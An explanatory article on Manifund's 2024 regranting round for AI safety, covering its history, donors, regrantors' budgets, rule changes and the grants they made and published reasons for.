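# Manifund's 2024 regranting program for AI safety projects

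## What regranting is and how Manifund's first round went in 2023

In regranting, a donor gives budgets to several individuals, each of whom decides alone what to fund. These individuals are called regrantors, and the payments they recommend are called regrants. Manifund, a small American charity, has run a regranting program every year since 2023 for AI safety, which is research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Each yearly cycle of budgets is called a round. The 2024 round was the second, and it kept the first round's method and many of its difficulties.

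A foundation normally chooses grants through a committee or salaried program officers. A regrantor gives away someone else's money, usually while holding another job, often in the field being funded. The hope is that regrantors hear of promising projects before a foundation does and can approve grants within days. But they may be busy, and may mostly hear about the projects of people they already know.

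### From the FTX Future Fund to Manifund

The model came from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund spent 2022 testing ways to give away large sums. In February of that year, it offered part-time grantmakers, called regrantors, budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars and about six months to spend them (Aschenbrenner and Beckstead, 2022, *The Future Fund’s regranting program*). Staff screened each recommendation, mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest. The fund paid regrantors according to the quality and volume of their grants and did not publish their names.

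The FTX Future Fund (2022) was more excited about regranting than about any other funding method it was testing. By mid-June its regrantors, who numbered more than 100, had between them made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, out of more than $100 million set aside, though over half of them had made no grants. The fund's staff would not have known about most of the projects otherwise, and they spent less than half as much time per dollar on regranting as on their open call for applications. They also thought they would have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without any special deference to the regrantor. These figures suggest that regrantors were useful mostly for finding projects, and much less for seeing merit that the staff would have missed.

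The experiment never got a proper evaluation. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the fund's team resigned in an open letter warning that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its existing grant commitments, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). A 2023 survey of funders, *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, estimated the loss at several hundred million dollars a year compared with earlier expectations. ("EA" is effective altruism, the movement from which much AI safety funding comes.) The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes many small grants in the field, was short by $450,000 a month. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work and now called Coefficient Giving, had money but too few people to spend it, with only one grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety. With $2 million,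 Manifund could do little about the shortage of money, but it had a better chance of easing the shortage of grantmakers, since regranting adds people who can judge proposals.

Manifund owed its existence partly to the same fund. One of the Future Fund's regrants was a $1 million investment in Manifold Markets, a company whose website lets people bet play money on future events. In 2022 Manifold used another $500,000 from the Future Fund to set up a charity so that users could turn their play money into donations. Early in 2023 Austin Chen, of Manifold, and Rachel Weinberg built a website for that charity where people could trade impact certificates, which are shares in a charitable project that pay out if the project later wins a prize. Weinberg worked on Manifund full time and Chen about half time, and they were the only staff. They had met at a conference in August 2022 and married in June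 2023, according to Manifund's *YC W24 Application*.

Manifund started regranting almost by accident. In May 2023, during a lull while its certificate projects were under way, it was introduced to an anonymous donor it calls D. D liked what the Future Fund had done and wanted to fund regrantors of their own with about $1.5 million. Manifund already had a website, a tax-exempt charity and a way of paying people, and it announced the program in July.

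### How a regrant worked

Under the process Manifund described in its launch announcement, a donor gives money to Manifund, which is a charity, and divides it among regrantors. A regrantor picks a project, normally after talking with the people behind it, and publishes an explanation of the grant. Manifund then checks that the grant is legitimate, legal and in line with its charitable mission, and releases the money. Manifund promised that this would usually take less than two weeks from the first conversation. People could also post proposals on the site through a standing open call, and both regrantors and ordinary donors could support them.

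Manifund's program involved smaller sums than the Future Fund's and differed from it in two other ways. Regrantors were unpaid, because Chen thought that payment schemes were hard to get right and that the Future Fund's might have created bad incentives. Manifund also published the regrantor's name, the recipient's name, the amount and the reasons for each grant, so that outsiders could criticize decisions and regrantors could build a track record. Some projects could not use the program because of this, and Manifund referred sensitive proposals to LTFF, Open Philanthropy or the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), another funder of AI safety work. Chen put the chance that Manifund would give up full openness within a year at perhaps 30%.

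### Two tiers of regrantors

D's money paid for five large budgets. Manifund thought five people were too few for a lively discussion or a wide range of grants, so it added a second tier of small budgets, funded mainly by a general support grant from SFF. The figures below come from Manifund's review of 2023.

| | Large regrantors | Small regrantors |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 5 | 11 |
| Who chose them | Donor D | Manifund |
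| Budget each | Up to about $400,000 | About $50,000 |
| Total pool | $1.4 million | $400,000 |
| Grants initiated | 5 | 11 |
| Grants supported | 15 | 41 |
| Manifund's own score | 7/10 | 8/10 |

The pool doesn't cover every budget in full in either tier. Five budgets of $400,000 total $2 million, and eleven budgets of $50,000 total $550,000. Manifund did this deliberately in the small tier because it expected some regrantors to drop out or do nothing.

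D picked five respected people in technical AI safety. Evan Hubinger and Tristan Hume were researchers at the AI company Anthropic, Adam Gleave ran the research nonprofit FAR AI, Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, and Leopold Aschenbrenner had co-written the Future Fund's original announcement. For its own tier, Manifund took a risk on people with little or no record as grantmakers, a policy it called "hits-based delegating". Some came from public applications after the launch, including Ryan Kidd, co-director of the AI safety training program MATS, and the forecaster Nuño Sempere.

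Chen and Weinberg also gave themselves $50,000 each, which drew the sharpest criticism of the launch. An anonymous commenter objected that Weinberg was young, had no grantmaking experience and was the founder's partner. Chen answered that the two people building the site needed to use it for real. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad and said she had at first told Chen she didn't want the role. She still thought the decision was right on balance, because making grants had already led her to fix many small faults in the site. Other commenters asked why $5,000 or $10,000 would not have been enough for that. This seems a fair question, and Chen's reply that $10,000 amounts to a single grant only partly answers it.

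One commenter criticized the method itself, arguing that if regranting works by drawing on personal networks, regrantors who share a network will keep finding the same projects. Chen conceded that the first cohort was "extremely US/Bay Area-centric", and Weinberg was disappointed to have hardly anyone from Britain.

Manifund opened the round to biosecurity, forecasting and other causes, but most of its funding in 2023 went to projects labeled technical AI safety. They received $1.57 million of the $2.06 million that Manifund sent to projects through all its programs that year. AI governance, meaning work on laws and institutions, received $112,000.

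### What the scores rest on

In its review, Manifund rated regranting overall 7 out of 10. It also reported D's opinion from a midpoint review in September 2023: the grants were "somewhat better than initially expected", and D was open to renewing the program, "pending other considerations". This is encouraging but weak evidence, because outsiders don't know what D had expected, and D's view comes only through Manifund, which had strong reasons to want a second round. Manifund admitted that project quality was among the hardest things for it to assess, since the point of regranting is to hand decisions to people who know more. Its evidence was that nearly every grant met at least one of three conditions: someone with special knowledge of the team or the work had vouched for it, the money made a difference that other funders would not have made (or not in time), or it was the sort of obviously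 good grant that LTFF would make. The last condition is in tension with the second, because if LTFF would have funded the project anyway, Manifund's grant added little beyond speed.

Speed did sometimes matter. Aschenbrenner gave a group of junior alignment researchers $200,000 for computing costs a couple of days after their mentor, Ethan Perez, told him they were badly held up. He gave another $200,000 two months later, after seeing their progress. Gavriel Kleinwaks, the only regrantor focused on biosecurity, put $41,700 into a proposal to the British government that had an October deadline.

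In *Quick thoughts on Manifund’s application to Open Philanthropy*, Sempere (2023) thought Manifund's technical skill was far ahead of its nearest competitor's, though he cautioned that his own $50,000 budget might affect his judgment. He saw the use of Chen's time as a major drawback, because a capable engineer has other valuable things to do. He considered Manifund's value still undetermined, and suggested comparing a year of its grants with those of LTFF's parent organization, SFF and Open Philanthropy. Manifund's review contains no such comparison.

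### A small regrantor's experience

Joel Becker, who joined the small tier through the public applications, expected his wide professional network to be his advantage. He had once run a selective fellowship and believed he was good at spotting talent, so he planned to ask his contacts for recommendations and choose grants based more on the person than the project. This mostly didn't work, as only one of the eight projects to which he committed about $50,000 in total came from asking his contacts. Another grant relied on private information he would have had anyway.

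Becker was unsure why. He suspected that leads come from conversations in person, and 2023 had been an isolated year for him. Part of a $50,000 budget is also too small to prompt the most welcome kind of suggestion, that a particular person should start a particular organization. And people asked for recommendations don't usually think up new projects. The one contact who gave him a lead recommended someone whom that contact had already funded as a regrantor elsewhere.

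The larger regrantors found their leads through closer ties. Hubinger had mentored Jesse Hoogland before giving $100,000 to the project that became the research group Timaeus. Gleave gave $10,500 for introductory materials on a branch of learning theory to a researcher he had mentored and still worked with. Working relationships like these seem to supply better leads than making inquiries, but they are also what critics of narrow networks objected to.

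Becker was happier with his other policy of seeking out grants that might otherwise go unfunded because they were small, politically awkward or for people who had not thought of applying. Three of his recipients asked for money only because of him. He was the first donor to nearly all of his projects, and most of them later raised significantly more from others. He became more confident in regrantors relative to central grantmakers. Still, he warned that a regrantor has few leads and uses the best ones first, so early grants look unusually strong. If he is right, the results of a first round make regranting look more effective than it is.

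### The problems that the second round inherited

Regrantors were slow to spend at first, and a week after the launch they had committed only about $70,000. In *What we're funding (week 1)*, Austin Chen (2023) was pleased with the publicity and the quality of the people applying for budgets, but he suspected that regrantors were busy, that writeups took them a while, and that each was waiting for another to pay first. Manifund's next update, *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, called this waiting "funding chicken".

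The large regrantors made fewer grants than the small ones and talked less with their colleagues. Manifund argues persuasively that people with that kind of reputation are in demand, and that $400,000 is not enough to make them set aside much time. Hubinger was the exception. He made nine grants, and Manifund raised his budget in response.

Until the last weeks of the year, a large part of D's money looked likely to go unspent. Then Hendrycks, Hubinger and Gleave submitted many recommendations before their budgets expired. At least one payment seems to have been made after the new year, since Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* dates a $190,000 grant from Hendrycks to January 2024. Manifund thought the regrantors could have-found somewhat better projects earlier or funded the same ones sooner, and that the expiry date had encouraged them to wait, rather than that the best opportunities happened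 to appear in December. The recommendations also exceeded the remaining money, so Manifund refused two that it would otherwise have approved and apologized to the applicants for possibly giving them false hopes.

More money would have spared those two applicants, but Manifund had trouble raising it. It had asked Open Philanthropy for $5 million and got nothing. It also failed to win regranting money from Lightspeed Grants, another new funder. Manifund had hoped that good regrants would lead people to top up the regrantors' budgets, but individual donors overwhelmingly preferred to pick projects through the open call. Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application* (2023) reported that it had raised about $2.4 million since its founding. D had given $1.5 million of that and had not yet promised to do so again.

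## The 2024 round's donors, regrantors, budgets and rules

Manifund seems not to have publicly announced its 2024 round. The best evidence comes from a funding application that set out the plan, the transaction lists on regrantors' profile pages, and a grants dashboard that Manifund published later. Together these give a fairly good idea of the round's size and three regrantors' budgets, but they don't identify the donor.

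### The plan and the unnamed donor

Early in 2024, Manifund asked Meta Charity Funders, a group of donors who support charities that help other charities, for $500,000. In its application, *Meta Charity Funder Round 2 App*, Manifund put its first regranting round at $1.9 million and said it would launch a second in April, worth $1.5 million and mainly for regrantors with expertise in AI safety. It also hoped to run rounds for other causes that year and to move between $10 million and $100 million through all its programs. Over the previous year, it had moved about $3.3 million with the equivalent of one and a half full-time employees.

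Manifund did not say in the application who would provide the $1.5 million, and no reliable public source names the donor. Donor D is the obvious candidate because they gave the same amount for the 2023 round and were open to renewing, but nothing confirms this. The transaction lists don't identify the donor, because they show each budget as a deposit from "Manifund Bank" regardless of who gave the money. Small donors contributed almost nothing to the budgets whose lists cover the whole round. Between the 2024 and 2025 deposits, the regrantor Ryan Kidd received one outside gift to his budget, of $100, and Neel Nanda received none.

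### Who held budgets

Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, was new to the program. Manifund made its first deposit in his account, of $250,000, in about spring 2024. Kidd and Adam Gleave, both regrantors in 2023, received deposits at around the same time. We can reasonably treat these deposits as budgets, because Kidd mentioned in a writeup from about May 2024 that he had five times the previous year's budget, and his deposits had risen from $50,000 to $250,000.

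| Regrantor | 2023 budget | 2024 budget | Granted from the 2024 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | None | $250,000 | About $117,000 before his next budget arrived |
| Ryan Kidd | $50,000 | $250,000 | About $236,000 before his next budget arrived |
| Adam Gleave | $400,000 | $225,000 | About $102,000 by late 2024 |

These three budgets total $725,000, nearly half of the planned $1.5 million. If the other budgets were similar, the round would have funded only six or seven regrantors, compared with 16 in 2023.

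Joel Becker was probably one of the others. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors*, a 2026 list of people it hoped to recruit, shows him as a regrantor in every year of the program, but without budget figures. It also lists Leopold Aschenbrenner, Dan Hendrycks and Evan Hubinger as past regrantors, without the years they served. All three made grants in 2024, but they might have used money left over from 2023.

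The dates suggest that Hendrycks's $190,000 grant of January 2024 came from an earlier budget, since he made it about three months before the 2024 round's planned launch. It is unclear whether Hubinger received a new budget, because Manifund reports only that he and Becker together gave $38,000 to the China-focused publication ChinaTalk between September 2023 and August 2024. Aschenbrenner is more likely to have received one. His two grants to Ethan Perez's group in 2023 came to $400,000, roughly the most that any large regrantor started with, and he later paid for a pilot benchmarking project at Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI progress. He must therefore have received more money, most likely from the 2024 round.

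The full list of 2024 budgets in Longterm Wiki's *Funding Program* (2026) seems to be for the wrong year. It has 13 budgets, the largest of them $350,000 and eight of them $100,000. Manifund had 13 regrantors in 2025, and Nanda's main deposits that year came to $350,000. None of the three budgets in the table above is on the list. The site's own automated check also failed to confirm its claimed total of $1.4 million.

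### Checking the total

The $1.5 million was a plan, and Manifund may have raised or spent a different amount. Its dashboard, *Where regrantors give*, lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million that regrantors had made by about the middle of 2026. Of these, 146 grants worth $2.0 million belong to the 2025 round, which Manifund counts from the second quarter of that year. This leaves 185 grants worth $3.1 million for the first two rounds. Subtracting the 2023 pools of $1.8 million gives a rough estimate of $1.3 million for 2024, or $1.2 million using the $1.9 million figure that Manifund later gave for the first round.

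Both estimates fall short of the plan, but timing may explain most of the difference. Nanda still had about $133,000 of his 2024 budget when his 2025 money arrived, and he appears to have kept it. Kidd made eight more grants in April and May 2025, worth $69,100 in total, before he received his next budget. The dashboard includes those grants in the 2025 round, although the money came from his 2024 budget. Adding these two amounts to the estimates gives between $1.4 million and $1.5 million.

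The close match with the plan may be partly luck. The subtraction assumes that regrantors spent all of the 2023 money, but Gleave had used only $35,530 of his $400,000 when Manifund took back the other $364,470 and gave him a new budget. Some of what it took back may never have existed as cash, since the 2023 pool didn't cover every budget in full. Any cash left over from 2023 would make the 2024 total higher than these estimates. The planned $1.5 million is still the best single figure, but it could be wrong by a few hundred thousand dollars.

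### From writeup to payment

A $1,500 grant from Gleave shows how the process worked. In spring 2024 he paid for Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, to present a paper at a machine learning conference in Vienna. Manifund's standard writeup covers the case for a grant, the regrantor's reservations, how they chose the amount, and any conflicts of interest. Gleave thought the paper was good and the trip a very cheap way to publicize it, but he worried that such theoretical work might never make AI safer in practice. He asked Skalse what the travel would cost, checked that the figure was reasonable, and added something for food. He also disclosed that he had once supervised Skalse, who was by then a contractor for Gleave's organization, FAR AI.

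Regrantors can't withdraw their budgets as cash. They can only give the money to projects. A project may set a minimum amount that it needs to go ahead, and regrantors sometimes offer exactly that much and leave the rest to other donors. Once a project has its money on the site, the recipient asks to withdraw it. Kidd's own list includes a withdrawal because his training program, MATS, raises money through the same account. Around spring 2024, MATS received donations of $80,000 and $1,040, then withdrew the full $81,040.

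Manifund reviews each grant before it releases the money, and it can veto a grant for any reason. It tells donors that they can't veto grants, arguing in *Ways to give* that donor vetoes would take up everyone's time without making the grants much better. Under a later version of its rules, donors giving $50,000 or more can work with Manifund to nominate regrantors who share their values.

Manifund asks large donors to add 5% for its running costs. It says it prefers this to raising money separately because the fee tests whether donors find its work worth paying for. The test is weak at this scale because the fee on $1.5 million would be $75,000, while Manifund was asking Meta Charity Funders for $500,000 to support four or five full-time staff and larger experiments. It isn't clear whether the 2024 donor paid the fee.

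As in 2023, Manifund published every grant and referred confidential projects to other funders, but it let some details stay private. Aschenbrenner wrote on Manifund's site that he set the amount for the Epoch pilot after reviewing a proposed budget, but that the budget is confidential. Published details can also disappear later; Kidd's list includes a $20,000 payment from 2024 that is now labeled only "Project deleted".

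### How the rules changed

Manifund tightened its rules at some point, mainly on lobbying and on grants that might benefit the regrantor. Two early versions of its regranting page have the same rules. The version that is probably older also includes a credit to the FTX Future Fund for pioneering regranting. The table compares these early rules with the stricter ones Manifund published later.

| | Early rules | Later rules |
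|---|---|---|
| Causes | No official limits, but most regrantors focus on global catastrophic risks | The same, with AI safety named as the specific focus |
| Politics | No donations to political campaigns | Generally no donations to political campaigns or lobbying |
| Manifund's veto | Manifund will "strongly defer" to regrantors | Manifund expects to "often defer" to them |
| Regrantors' own projects | Regrantors may fund them, with extra scrutiny | Regrantors may fund them only in certain circumstances, and the projects must meet a higher standard |
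| Regrantors' own salaries | No rule | Regrantors generally may not pay them |

None of the versions has a date, but the later one includes praise for the research group Timaeus that Gleave wrote in about August 2024, and a passage from Aschenbrenner's writeup for the Epoch pilot, so it must be from late in the 2024 round at the earliest. Manifund probably wrote it before Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, because it uses the old name. The early rules, or something close to them, probably applied for at least the first few months of the round.

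The rule on regrantors' own projects probably matters most in practice, because people who know a field well tend to have ties to the projects they want to fund. Gleave disclosed two such ties when he gave Timaeus $50,000 in 2024. He was an informal adviser who met its team about once a month, and its founder worked from an office run by FAR AI, which might earn a little more if Timaeus grew. The early rules required extra scrutiny only for a regrantor's own projects, and it was unclear whether Timaeus counted as one of Gleave's. The later rules also cover projects that a regrantor advises, so they would clearly apply. Manifund still judges each case, by a higher standard that it doesn't define.

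### What was different from 2023

The planned budget was about a fifth smaller than the first round's, and Manifund seems to have divided it more evenly. In 2023 a large regrantor could have eight times as much as a small one. Gleave, a large regrantor in 2023, and Kidd, a small one, had 2024 budgets within $25,000 of each other. Nanda, who had no record as a Manifund regrantor, received as much as Kidd. Big differences may have remained among the regrantors whose budgets are unknown.

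Manifund doesn't seem to have explained these amounts, but they fit what it had learned in the first round, when regrantors with large budgets were slow to make grants. Kidd had spent exactly $50,000 by the end of his first budget, while Gleave had used less than a tenth of his. If Manifund wanted to move money to people who would use it, the change worked fairly well. Kidd spent nearly all of his larger budget, and Gleave gave away almost three times as much in about seven months as he had from his whole first budget. Nanda spent less than half of his in roughly a year. That isn't a serious problem if he was waiting for better projects, and because he could keep the unspent money, he avoided a year-end rush like the one in 2023.

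Manifund moved toward AI safety mostly through its choice of who received budgets. For 2024 it planned to rely mainly on AI safety specialists, but its rules still let them fund other causes, as in 2023. Kidd, for example, gave $4,000 to a symposium on preventing pandemics and $1,000 to a forum on animal advocacy.

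## What the 2024 regrantors funded and the reasons they published

Most of the round's known grants were for a few thousand dollars, but three large ones made up about two-fifths of the money. Regrantors made all three around the start of 2025, to organizations that already had other funders. In *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025), Jesse Richardson, who had recently joined Manifund, praised three other past grants and listed these three as poorer fits for regranting. He called his views "low-confidence, hot takes". Austin Chen added that Manifund wasn't calling the grants bad, and that some of the recipients deserved much more money. Their main complaint was that these organizations could have raised the money in other ways.

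### Epoch's confidential benchmark

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave Epoch $200,000 in January 2025 to pilot a new benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI models. The public proposal was only a few sentences long. It listed the costs as fees for running AI models, people to label data, a software engineer and part of some researchers' salaries, but didn't describe the test.

Aschenbrenner gave his reasons on the grant's Manifund page, *For tracking and predicting future AI progress to AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) He thought highly of Epoch's earlier work and its team, and argued that credible forecasts of when AI could automate AI research would help policymakers. His reservations were that the pilot might fail and that Epoch had other funding, though none for this project. Chen found the writeup "somewhat sparser than we'd prefer"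 but approved the grant, accepting that Epoch didn't want competitors to copy its idea. He expected Epoch to publish more when it released the benchmark, perhaps the pilot in the spring and the full version in the summer.

Richardson objected that the secrecy kept other funders from learning about the project, and that $200,000 from a single regrantor was a lot for a program meant to get small projects started. He also wondered whether the lack of other money for the pilot meant that Epoch's leaders and existing funders valued it less than Epoch's other work. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn and $400,000 from Likith Govindaiah in the same month, both for general support. This strengthens the objection, since Epoch could presumably have spent some of that money on the pilot.

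Richardson's most serious worry was that the benchmark might speed up AI development. Companies increasingly train models by rewarding them for correct answers, so a large set of hard problems with checkable answers can be used to train models as well as test them. He pointed to FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, which OpenAI had commissioned and could see, except for a held-back portion. He admitted he didn't know whether the new benchmark would speed up development or who would own it.

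Aschenbrenner seems not to have answered these criticisms in public. Ryan Kidd did reply to someone with concerns about Epoch, and his reply suggests that he saw Manifund's money as a way to make Epoch less dependent on OpenAI. That is a good argument for general support, such as the $5,000 that Neel Nanda gave Epoch at about the same time, but a weaker one for a project whose ownership is secret.

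Confidentiality made sense while Epoch was building the benchmark, but almost two years later outsiders still can't tell whether the pilot worked. Manifund's page still has only the original short description, Epoch still lists the grant as a "Pilot for New Benchmark", and no public source seems to connect it to a released test.

### AI Frontiers and Hendrycks's own center

Around the same time, Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to AI Safety and Society, a planned online publication of the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. This was the largest known grant of the round. The publication would carry articles for a wide audience, written faster than academic papers and with more care than social media posts. The money was for writers, an editor, a project manager and marketing.

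In his writeup on Manifund's *High-quality, timely articles on AI safety*, Hendrycks cited the need for such a publication, the team's experience in journalism and the center's many academic contacts. He worried that it might struggle to find enough good articles and would need a lot of marketing to attract readers. Under conflicts of interest, he wrote only that he would advise the project. This was true but incomplete, because the proposal named him as a team member and he later became editor-in-chief.

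Richardson thought the money was reasonably spent but objected to routing it through a regrantor. Donors who value the work of Hendrycks's center can give to it directly. Regranting is for donors who value his ability to find good work elsewhere, and this grant didn't use that ability. Richardson would be less keen to continue the program if regrantors mostly used it this way.

Hendrycks disputed the choice of example. He told Manifund that the publication was only a couple of weeks old, and that his earlier grant for a benchmark of hazardous knowledge was similar and had had more time to prove itself. That is a fair reply to criticism of the publication's quality, but Richardson had praised its first articles, and Hendrycks didn't answer his point about direct donations. In spring 2024, Kidd had been more cautious about a different project from the same center. He thought the center was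 great but wanted to look first for projects that Open Philanthropy and other large funders were less likely to support.

The publication launched in spring 2025 as AI Frontiers. In 2026, Manifund listed Hendrycks among the people it would like as regrantors again and mentioned AI Frontiers as one of two results of his grants. Manifund gave no readership figures for the publication or examples of its influence, so the grant's effect is hard to judge.

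### SaferAI

In February 2025, Adam Gleave granted $100,000 to SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management standards and rates how well leading AI companies manage their risks. SaferAI had asked for $300,000, mainly to hire machine learning researchers and research assistants, give its senior part-time staff more work, and start paying its executive director, Siméon Campos, who had been living on other grants.

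Gleave was impressed that SaferAI had become a respected source on AI risk management so soon after starting in 2023. But he thought that fast growth, inexperienced leaders and a wide mix of projects would strain its management. He would gladly have funded the full $300,000 but didn't have the money, so he gave most of his remaining budget and kept a little for small projects. He said he hadn't searched widely, so he was claiming only that SaferAI was good enough to fund, not that it was the best choice.

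Richardson expanded on Gleave's reservation, arguing that if SaferAI lacked management capacity as well as money, more funding would achieve less there than at a group that lacked only money. He preferred funding a salary for Campos to funding more junior staff. He also noted that SaferAI already had several funders.

Gleave defended the grant, telling Manifund that SaferAI was one of very few policy groups to have made any progress in the European Union and the only one he could think of in France. SaferAI also couldn't take money from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder. This is the best of the replies because it explains why a regrantor's money might make a difference even to a group with several other funders. It doesn't address the strain on management, although Gleave had raised that problem himself and SaferAI planned to narrow its work over the following six months.

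SaferAI reported its results on Manifund in one line, listing general support and the hiring of two machine learning researchers. The money seems to have gone where SaferAI had said it would, but the line doesn't show whether the new staff helped or whether management became a problem.

### The three grants' share of the round

The three grants total $550,000, about 42% of the roughly $1.3 million that regrantors seem to have given away in the round and 37% of the planned $1.5 million.

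This assumes that all three grants came from 2024 budgets, which is very likely. Gleave had $122,898 of his 2024 money left in late 2024, close to the roughly $125,000 he said he had left when he funded SaferAI. He also described the grant as around a quarter of his total Manifund budget, but that fits only the $400,000 he had received in 2023, since the grant was 44% of his 2024 budget.

Hendrycks must also have received new money, judging by his earlier grant for the hazardous knowledge benchmark. The researchers had asked for $280,000, but on Manifund's *Removing Hazardous Knowledge from AIs* page, Rachel Weinberg apologized for cutting this to $190,000, all that remained for all regrantors. Hendrycks could hardly have found another $250,000 a year later without a new budget. The same reasoning applies to Aschenbrenner, who had already given away $400,000 in 2023. Their budgets and the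 known budgets of Gleave, Kidd and Nanda total at least $1.175 million, leaving about $325,000 of the planned total for everyone else.

Weinberg's comment also confirms that this grant belongs to the 2023 round, although Manifund dates it to January 2024. The distinction matters because this may be the most successful grant with a 2024 date. Two students at the University of California, Berkeley led the project, advised by Hendrycks, and spent the money on consultants who wrote questions about biological, chemical and cyber threats. They wanted to measure dangerous knowledge in AI models and then remove it, a process researchers call unlearning. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), named for "Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy", presented the 3,668 multiple-choice questions at a leading machine learning conference. Manifund now describes the benchmark as the standard test of hazardous knowledge in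 unlearning research.

### Grants to researchers

The regrantors' smaller grants show more of the searching that Richardson wanted. The table lists the main ones from Nanda's, Kidd's and Gleave's profiles, with approximate dates.

| Project | Regrantor | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent research on sparse autoencoders | Nanda | $55,000 | Mid-2024 |
| Timaeus | Gleave | $50,000 | Summer 2024 |
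| AI safety textbook | Kidd | $39,000 | Spring 2024 |
| Communications strategy and career support for Alex Lintz | Gleave | $38,952 | Summer 2024 |
| PIBBSS research programs | Kidd | $25,000 | Autumn 2024 |
| Computing for four MATS scholars | Nanda | $16,047 | Autumn 2024 |
| Weekend training course in Australia | Kidd | $14,901 | Late 2024 |
| Research on unfaithful chain of thought | Nanda | $11,000 | Winter 2024–25 |
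| 2024 review of AI safety research | Nanda and Kidd | $9,000 | Autumn 2024 |

Nanda mostly funded work close to his own. About $70,000 of the $117,000 he gave went to three projects on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret. Another $13,000 went to two projects on unfaithful chain of thought, where the reasoning a model writes doesn't match how it reached its answer. In 2026, Manifund praised him for finding grants through early-career researchers he met while mentoring. He was well placed to judge these projects, but his grants wouldn't have suited a donor who wanted a broad spread of research.

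Gleave was more willing to back research that he doubted. He gave $10,000 for two researchers to spend three months working together in Montreal on a theoretical approach to safe AI. He was skeptical of the approach, but enough other people were excited about it that he thought a cheap test was worthwhile. His grant to Lintz partly paid for work already done. Lintz had started an organization that didn't succeed after the funding he reasonably expected fell through. Gleave said he wouldn't normally pay for such work afterward, but he wanted Lintz to be able to try again.

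Gleave had similar doubts about Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. The group wanted to apply its methods to practical safety problems and extend its funding from six months to about a year. Gleave admired how quickly it had built a strong team and produced research, and he partly credited it for other researchers' interest in the subject. But he hadn't had time to examine the work in depth and asked others not to defer to him on it. He had seen elegant theories of neural networks explain little in practice, and he was counting on the team to change direction if this theory failed.

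According to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), Timaeus received grants of $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, after Gleave's grant. In June 2026 it announced that it was merging into a new organization, Resolution, which received $160 million from the same funder. This supports Gleave's opinion of the team, but his money probably made little difference to its later success, because Timaeus had raised about $600,000 in 2023 and was still getting money from SFF in 2024.

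Evan Hubinger's grants from this period are harder to trace. At some point he gave money to MATS, Kidd's training program, and Manifund found this less exciting than his grants to the researchers he had mentored there. MATS received $150,000 in late 2023 and $80,000 in spring 2024, but Kidd's transaction list doesn't include donors' names, so either payment could be Hubinger's.

### Kidd's small grants

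Kidd spread his money more widely than any other regrantor whose 2024 grants are well documented. Before April 2025 he made 24 payments from his new budget, totaling about $168,000, and 15 of them were for $5,000 or less.

The largest of these grants was $39,000 for a textbook, a free online introduction to AI safety. This was the minimum that would let its main writer work on it full time for six months. Kidd thought that student groups needed ready-made courses and that Open Philanthropy and LTFF were unlikely to fund the book. He didn't know the writer well, and he expected the project to need a permanent home eventually. He also reasoned that, because his budget had grown fivefold, the textbook only had to be as good as a project he would have given $7,800 the year before. This is a practical way to spend a budget, but it lowers the standard for a grant whenever a regrantor receives more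 money. The book appears to have become the AI Safety Atlas, which Kidd later called "awesome" when he urged people to donate to it.

Kidd's grant to PIBBSS, which brings academics from other fields into AI safety, supported research that was more speculative than what MATS usually supports. He worried that PIBBSS was drifting toward mainstream topics and admitted that his money was "not very counterfactual", since the group already had a large budget. He therefore gave only the minimum it had asked for. He also tried to attract other donors by reposting his reasons on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *Why I funded PIBBSS*. The group was still running at the end of 2025, when another regrantor gave it $25,000.

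Kidd funded two projects in Australia, using local knowledge that larger funders probably lacked. He paid the full cost of a weekend course for people who wanted to move into AI safety research but couldn't leave their jobs, at roughly $460 to $600 per participant. The organizer hadn't yet found a good teaching assistant, and some graduates might make AI more powerful instead of safer. Early in 2025 he added $5,167 to rent an office in Sydney for two months. Kidd, who is Australian, disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to the group behind both projects.

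He sometimes calculated the amount he gave. About a quarter of the sessions at a conference on animals and AI were about whether AI systems might have feelings or moral rights, so he paid a quarter of the $5,500 cost, rounded up to $1,500. At other times he was nearly guessing, and he called the $2,000 he gave to a site that checks the accuracy of prediction markets somewhat arbitrary. Few of these small projects have published results that show what his money changed. One clear product is a documentary about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. He gave $6,000 to the project, and the filmmaker completed it.

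### ChinaTalk and the review of AI safety research

Richardson listed ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, among his favorites. Joel Becker and Hubinger supported it until August 2024. He put their total support at $37,000, $1,000 less than Manifund's later figure, and neither account shows how much they gave in 2024.

Becker thought ChinaTalk was short of money because philanthropists lacked expertise on China and feared the politics, and because advertisers were nervous. Its founder, Jordan Schneider, had been running it part time on about $35,000 a year. Between the first regrant and spring 2025, ChinaTalk grew from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers, and it covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek well before the company surprised most Western observers in January 2025. By 2026 it had five full-time staff. ChinaTalk lists Coefficient Giving and Anthropic among its past funders. Manifund says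 its regrants were the first outside funding and let Schneider do less paid consulting, which makes a good case for the early money. The August 2024 payment probably mattered less, because ChinaTalk was already growing.

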